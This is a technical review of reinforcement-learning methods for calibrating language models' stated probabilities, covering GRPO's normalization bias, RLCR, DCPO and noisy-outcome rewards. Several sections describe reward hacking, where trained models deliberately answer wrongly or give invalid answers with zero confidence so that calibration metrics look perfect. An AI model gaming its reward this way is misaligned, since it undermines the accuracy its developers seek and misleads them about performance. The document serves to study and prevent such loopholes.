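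If 70% of the group is unsafe, the best policy under the new reward is to write "0.70" for every message in it. The softmax probability of those tokens is then close to 1, as the probability of one label was under the 0/1 reward. The calibrated probability is therefore the number in the text, not the probability of its tokens.

SFT on label tokens reaches the same 0.7 more directly. Reinforcement learning is useful when the model has to reason or search for documents before it gives a probability, and there are no good examples of that reasoning or searching to train on.

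### What GRPO does to a proper score

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models on the log reward with four algorithms. All four raise the probability of outputs that earn more than a baseline. PPO trains a second model to predict the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the outputs sampled for the prompt, including the one being scored, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. The fourth algorithm was GRPO without the division.

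Their first task used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own frequency of "yes". A minimal model picked one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-perturbation experiments. Given a gene to suppress and 15 marker genes that describe a trait of the cell, it wrote the probability of a strong effect, from 1 to 99%. The test genes were absent from the training data. AUROC here compares positive with negative outcomes.

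| Algorithm | ECE, artificial task | AUROC, artificial task | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial task, the model trained with GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its ECE is what one would expect from a model that is always 99% confident and right 75.1% of the time.

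A group of two outputs shows why. Suppose the model writes 0.7 and 0.9 for a message from a set that is 70% unsafe. If the message is unsafe, 0.9 earns 0.25 more reward than 0.7. If it is safe, 0.7 earns 1.10 more than 0.9. On average, 0.7 earns 0.15 more, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, however large the difference in reward was. Training then favors 0.9, because it gets the +1 on 70% of the messages.

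Larger groups keep some information about size, but the distortion remains. All the numbers in a group face the same outcome. Let $\sigma_1$ be the spread (standard deviation) of their rewards when the message is unsafe and $\sigma_0$ the spread when it is safe. The division multiplies the influence of unsafe messages by $1/\sigma_1$ and that of safe ones by $1/\sigma_0$. In large groups, the model is therefore trained towards

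$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta/\sigma_1}{\eta/\sigma_1+(1-\eta)/\sigma_0}$$

instead of $\eta$. Suppose the model's numbers currently centre on 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.075. The slope of $\log q$ is $1/q$, so $\sigma_1$ is about $0.075/0.75=0.1$, and by the same reasoning $\sigma_0$ is about $0.075/0.25=0.3$. With $\eta=0.7$, the two weights are $0.7/0.1=7$ and $0.3/0.3=1$, and the target is 7/8, or 0.875. The numbers should come down from 0.75 to 0.7, but GRPO pushes them up.

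The target then moves as well. If the numbers lie close together around $m$, the spreads are in the ratio $\sigma_1:\sigma_0=(1-m):m$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\tilde\eta}{1-\tilde\eta}=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. When $\eta$ is above one half, the target is always higher than $m$, so training keeps raising $m$ toward the top of the scale. The outcome is the same as with a 0/1 reward, even though the score is proper.

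Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias for the Brier score in simulations and conjectured that it affects strictly proper scores in general. The small-spread formula supports this conjecture for two labels, because the slopes of any smooth proper score are in the ratio $(1-m):m$. Only the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation limits the bias, and it has little effect until the rewards in a group are almost identical.

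In the gene experiments, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four algorithms at the same late checkpoint to see where GRPO would end up. Stopping at the best validation reward would have reduced the damage. Bereket and Leskovec also balanced the positive and negative cases, although strong effects are rare in real experiments, so the models that were calibrated on this balanced data would overstate the chance of a strong effect in an ordinary screen.

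### More than two outcomes

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to any number of outcomes. If outcome $k$ has true probability $\eta_k$ and the rewards have spread $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, training in large groups moves the model towards probabilities proportional to $\eta_k/\sigma_k$, apart from the same small constant. These match the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal.

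With three or more outcomes, the distortion can flatten the probabilities instead of making them overconfident, and it can change which outcome is most likely. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spreads are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Subtracting the group's average doesn't cause this distortion. It only multiplies the expected update by $1-1/G$ in a group of $G$ outputs.

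They tested the division on AlphaBet, an agent that forecasts real events. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trains on 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecasts each question as of several dates before the answer was known. For each date, it searches the news available by then and writes a probability for every outcome. The reward is the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted output.

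The ablation compared training with and without the division, using the Brier score as the reward in one case and log loss in the other. Under both rewards, the division steadily worsened both scores but hardly changed how often the top outcome was right. Most of the worsening in the Brier score was in its reliability term. In these runs, the distortion did take the form of overconfidence.

Without the division, training reduced the Brier score on 230 held-out events from 0.731 to 0.626, on the 0-to-2 scale. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes would score 0.771. Better searching explains only a small part of the gain. When the original and trained models were given the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Replacing the original model's articles with those AlphaBet found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

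The log reward also has a small flaw. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid infinite penalties. If an outcome with a true probability of 0.0005 occurs, the model gets the same penalty whether it stated 0.0005 or 0, so it can slightly raise its expected reward by stating 0 and adding the 0.0005 to another outcome. The Brier score is bounded and needs no such floor.

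### Confidence in an answer and the incentive to be wrong

Many tasks have too many possible answers for a model to give each one a probability. The model then gives one answer and states how likely it is to be right. A proper score on that confidence alone creates a loophole, because the model can make its own success easy to predict. If it is 60% sure of its best answer and says so, its expected log score is

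$$0.6\log0.6+0.4\log0.4=-0.67 .$$

If it deliberately answers wrongly with a confidence near 0, it earns about 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes a remedy called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. An answer that is right with probability $p$ and stated with confidence $p$ earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with confidence 0 earns 0. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

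The same bonus does not rescue every score:

| Reward | Honest answer, 60% sure | Deliberate error, confidence near 0 | When the error pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score alone | −0.67 | 0 | Whenever the model is unsure |
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | 0 | Whenever the model is unsure |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.07 | 0 | Below about 65% sure |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 0.12 | 0 | Below 50% sure |
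| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0 | Never |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives the general conditions. Let a right answer with confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$. Honest confidence is optimal if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le0,$$

which makes $f$ rise with confidence and $g$ fall. (For a unique optimum the inequality has to be strict.) Now let $E(c)=c\,f(c)+(1-c)\,g(c)$ be the expected reward of an honest answer that is right with probability $c$. Its slope is

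$$E'(c)=f(c)-g(c)+\big[c f'(c)+(1-c)g'(c)\big]=f(c)-g(c),$$

because the first condition makes the bracket zero. Better answers therefore pay more as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. The gap between $f$ and $g$ is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that $f(0)\ge g(0)$. RLCR passes with nothing to spare, since both are 0. Doubling the Brier term gives $f(0)=-1$ and fails.

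The study then trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, with two documents removed from each question. Accuracy by difficulty was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
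| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The two faulty rewards did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where a deliberately wrong answer most often increases the reward. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. When the reward was the log or Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

A loophole does not always lead to a collapse. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term left accuracy at 32% even on the hard questions, while on another set it reduced accuracy to zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also found no collapse when it trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with correctness plus log score. But the same reward failed on a toy task, where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five draws. The model learned to give an invalid answer with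 confidence 0 nearly every time. Its accuracy and ECE were both zero, so it would have looked perfect if only calibration had been reported.

Multiplying the log term by a small weight mostly removes the loophole. With a weight of $1/\log 202$, or about 0.19, the condition fails only for confidence below 1/203. In the experiments, accuracy stayed close to the accuracy reached with the correctness-only reward.

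Rewards that satisfy the conditions can still lead to different errors when training falls short of the optimum. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. A reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one has the same optimum but penalizes overconfidence more. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.022, while stating 0.6 lowers it by 0.014. Models trained on such rewards were generally less overconfident, as the theory predicts, but the caution could also reduce accuracy. On one mathematics dataset, the logarithmic reward cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

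### How well RLCR works

The main experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on HotpotQA questions with up to two of the relevant paragraphs missing. The comparison included a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained by supervised learning to predict whether answers from the model trained with the 0/1 reward were right. AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

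| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other data | ECE, other data | AUROC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0/1 reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and made the stated confidence informative, which the 0/1 reward did not. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar data is still high. In the mathematics experiments, which used a different training set, the separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR (0.10) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's advantage there is that it needs only one model.

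Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration did not come from its prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before it states a number. Giving the same prompt to the 0/1-reward model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09.

RLCR's calibration seems to depend on the starting model. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 when training started from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.38 for the 0/1 reward. It reached only 0.23 when training started from Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36. All the RLCR runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so they do not test the reward with standard GRPO.

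### Why a fixed label set is easier

A classifier that reports one probability for "unsafe" cannot raise its score by making the event more predictable, because whether the message is unsafe does not depend on what the model writes. If 60% of similar messages are unsafe, reporting 0.6 gives an average log score of −0.67, and reporting 0.01 gives −2.77. The reward therefore needs no correctness bonus. The same holds for any number of labels if the model gives a probability to each, as AlphaBet does.

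The loophole can return if the developer asks for a label and a confidence instead. With two labels, neither answer is certain to be wrong, since "safe" is right 40% of the time. But answering "safe" with confidence 0.4 earns the same score as "unsafe" with confidence 0.6, so a proper score alone doesn't favor the more likely label. And if the scoring script accepts a refusal and counts it as a wrong answer, a refusal with confidence 0 again earns the maximum. Scoring the probability of "unsafe" directly avoids both problems.

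### A supervised loss on the label token

Many classifiers use the label token's own probability instead of a written one, which takes a few extra tokens. Yaldiz and colleagues propose removing the label token from the GRPO objective and training its probability with a separate log loss, while the model still learns its reasoning by GRPO. The target for this loss is a probability of 1 for the sampled label if it is right, and an equal probability for every label if it is wrong.

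The equal target keeps the label consistent with the reasoning trace, because the trace's conclusion never becomes less likely than the other labels. Training on the true label instead would teach the model to write "safe" after a trace whose conclusion is "unsafe" wherever such traces are usually wrong.

This consistency costs some calibration. Take outputs that the model cannot tell apart, whose labels are right with frequency $a$, and let there be $K$ labels. The chosen label has a target of 1 in a share $a$ of cases and $1/K$ in the rest. Log loss is lowest when the probability equals the average target:

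$$p=a+\frac{1-a}{K}.$$

With $a=0.7$ and two labels, the optimal $p$ is 0.85, so the model is still overconfident by 0.15, half its error rate. With five labels, the optimal $p$ is 0.76.

At the optimum, then, ECE would equal the error rate divided by the number of labels. The results for models tested on the type of data they trained on can be compared with this value. All figures are percentages:

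| Test set | Size | Error rate | ECE at the optimum | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 5 labels | 1.7B | 26.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 labels | 4B | 20.8 | 4.2 | 12.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 labels | 8B | 17.6 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Moderation, 2 labels | 1.7B | 11.5 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Moderation, 2 labels | 4B | 10.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Moderation, 2 labels | 8B | 11.5 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

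Every model remained more overconfident than the loss requires. One likely reason is that the new loss had a weight of only 0.001, so training may have ended well before the label probabilities settled.

Even so, the change lowered ECE relative to ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test set from the earlier comparison, and raised accuracy in eight. SFT still had lower ECE than the new models in nine of the 12. Isotonic regression reduced the new models' ECE on moderation to 2.8–3.8%, slightly below the 4.1–4.9% it achieved for ordinary GRPO.

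If training reached the optimum, a developer could undo the remaining bias without labelled data by converting each confidence $p$ to $(Kp-1)/(K-1)$. For two labels this is $2p-1$, which turns 0.85 back into 0.7. The measured values show that this conversion would not have been enough here.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their proof that accuracy and calibration can require opposite changes to an overconfident model. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. DCPO trains the reasoning tokens only on correctness and the confidence tokens only on a calibration reward.

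Under RLCR, by contrast, one reward applies to the whole output. Two wrong answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0 receive rewards of −0.81 and 0, and this difference also affects the reasoning tokens, although they did not cause it. Separating the rewards removes this noise. It also closes the loophole, because a deliberate error does not increase the reward for the tokens that determine the answer.

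The target for the confidence is a mixture of whether this particular answer is right and the share of right answers among all those sampled for the question. The share varies less from one sample to the next. The reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* points out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule.

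For example, suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right and the two numbers have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, the average absolute difference is smallest when it reports the median target, 0.85. The average squared difference would be smallest at the mean, 0.70, which matches the share of right answers. Ma and colleagues prove that the model's confidence is correct on average, but their proof assumes a strictly proper score, which the reward they use is not.

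They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with one combined reward | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mainly in accuracy. The pattern was the same on three programming tests, where DCPO had an average ECE of 0.175 and accuracy of 51.5%, compared with 0.186 and 48.2% for RLCR. Some of the mathematics tests are very small; the 2024 competition, on which RLCR did much worse than GRPO, has 30 problems.

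It is less clear whether a combined reward must reduce accuracy. The proof of conflict applies to the direction of a single training step, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the outputs themselves. The theorem behind RLCR instead shows that, when the model states its confidence in writing, the optimum doesn't require any loss of accuracy. In the original RLCR experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one point on both HotpotQA and mathematics.

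*Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried a form of separation, taking a model already trained with the 0/1 reward and applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. This prevented a collapse in accuracy, which held at 62.0%, but did not make the confidence informative. The AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. DCPO may have done better because it trains both parts together from the start.

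### Learning from a single noisy outcome

Under a proper score, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, but a single outcome is weak evidence about which report is better. When the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 beats reporting 0.9 by an average of 0.04 under the Brier score. But 0.9 scores better in 70% of cases, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.18. It takes about 20 independent outcomes for the average advantage to be as large as its standard error.

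In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding each forecast according to the game's actual result failed. They attribute the failure to the noise in single results and to training updates that made the reasoning trace an unsound basis for the forecast. All forecasts within a game also share one result, so thousands of plays provide far fewer independent outcomes.

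The solution has two parts. The first replaces the result of the game with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. The second excludes the reasoning from the training updates, either by having the model answer directly or by updating only on the forecast tokens. The model that answered directly was as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a much stronger general model not trained on the task.

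The trained model only matched the Brier score of the general model and of a simple table of past win rates. A developer with enough history to compute this reward could use the table itself as the forecaster. That option is rarely available in content moderation, because few messages have hundreds of close precedents, but several annotators' labels for the same message would reduce the noise in a similar way.

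Single outcomes can be enough in other settings. The gene-perturbation models learned from one result per case and reached an ECE of about 0.04 while reasoning freely, when the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation. AlphaBet also improved with one final result per question. The results from Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that noise can stop a proper score from working, but not that it always will.
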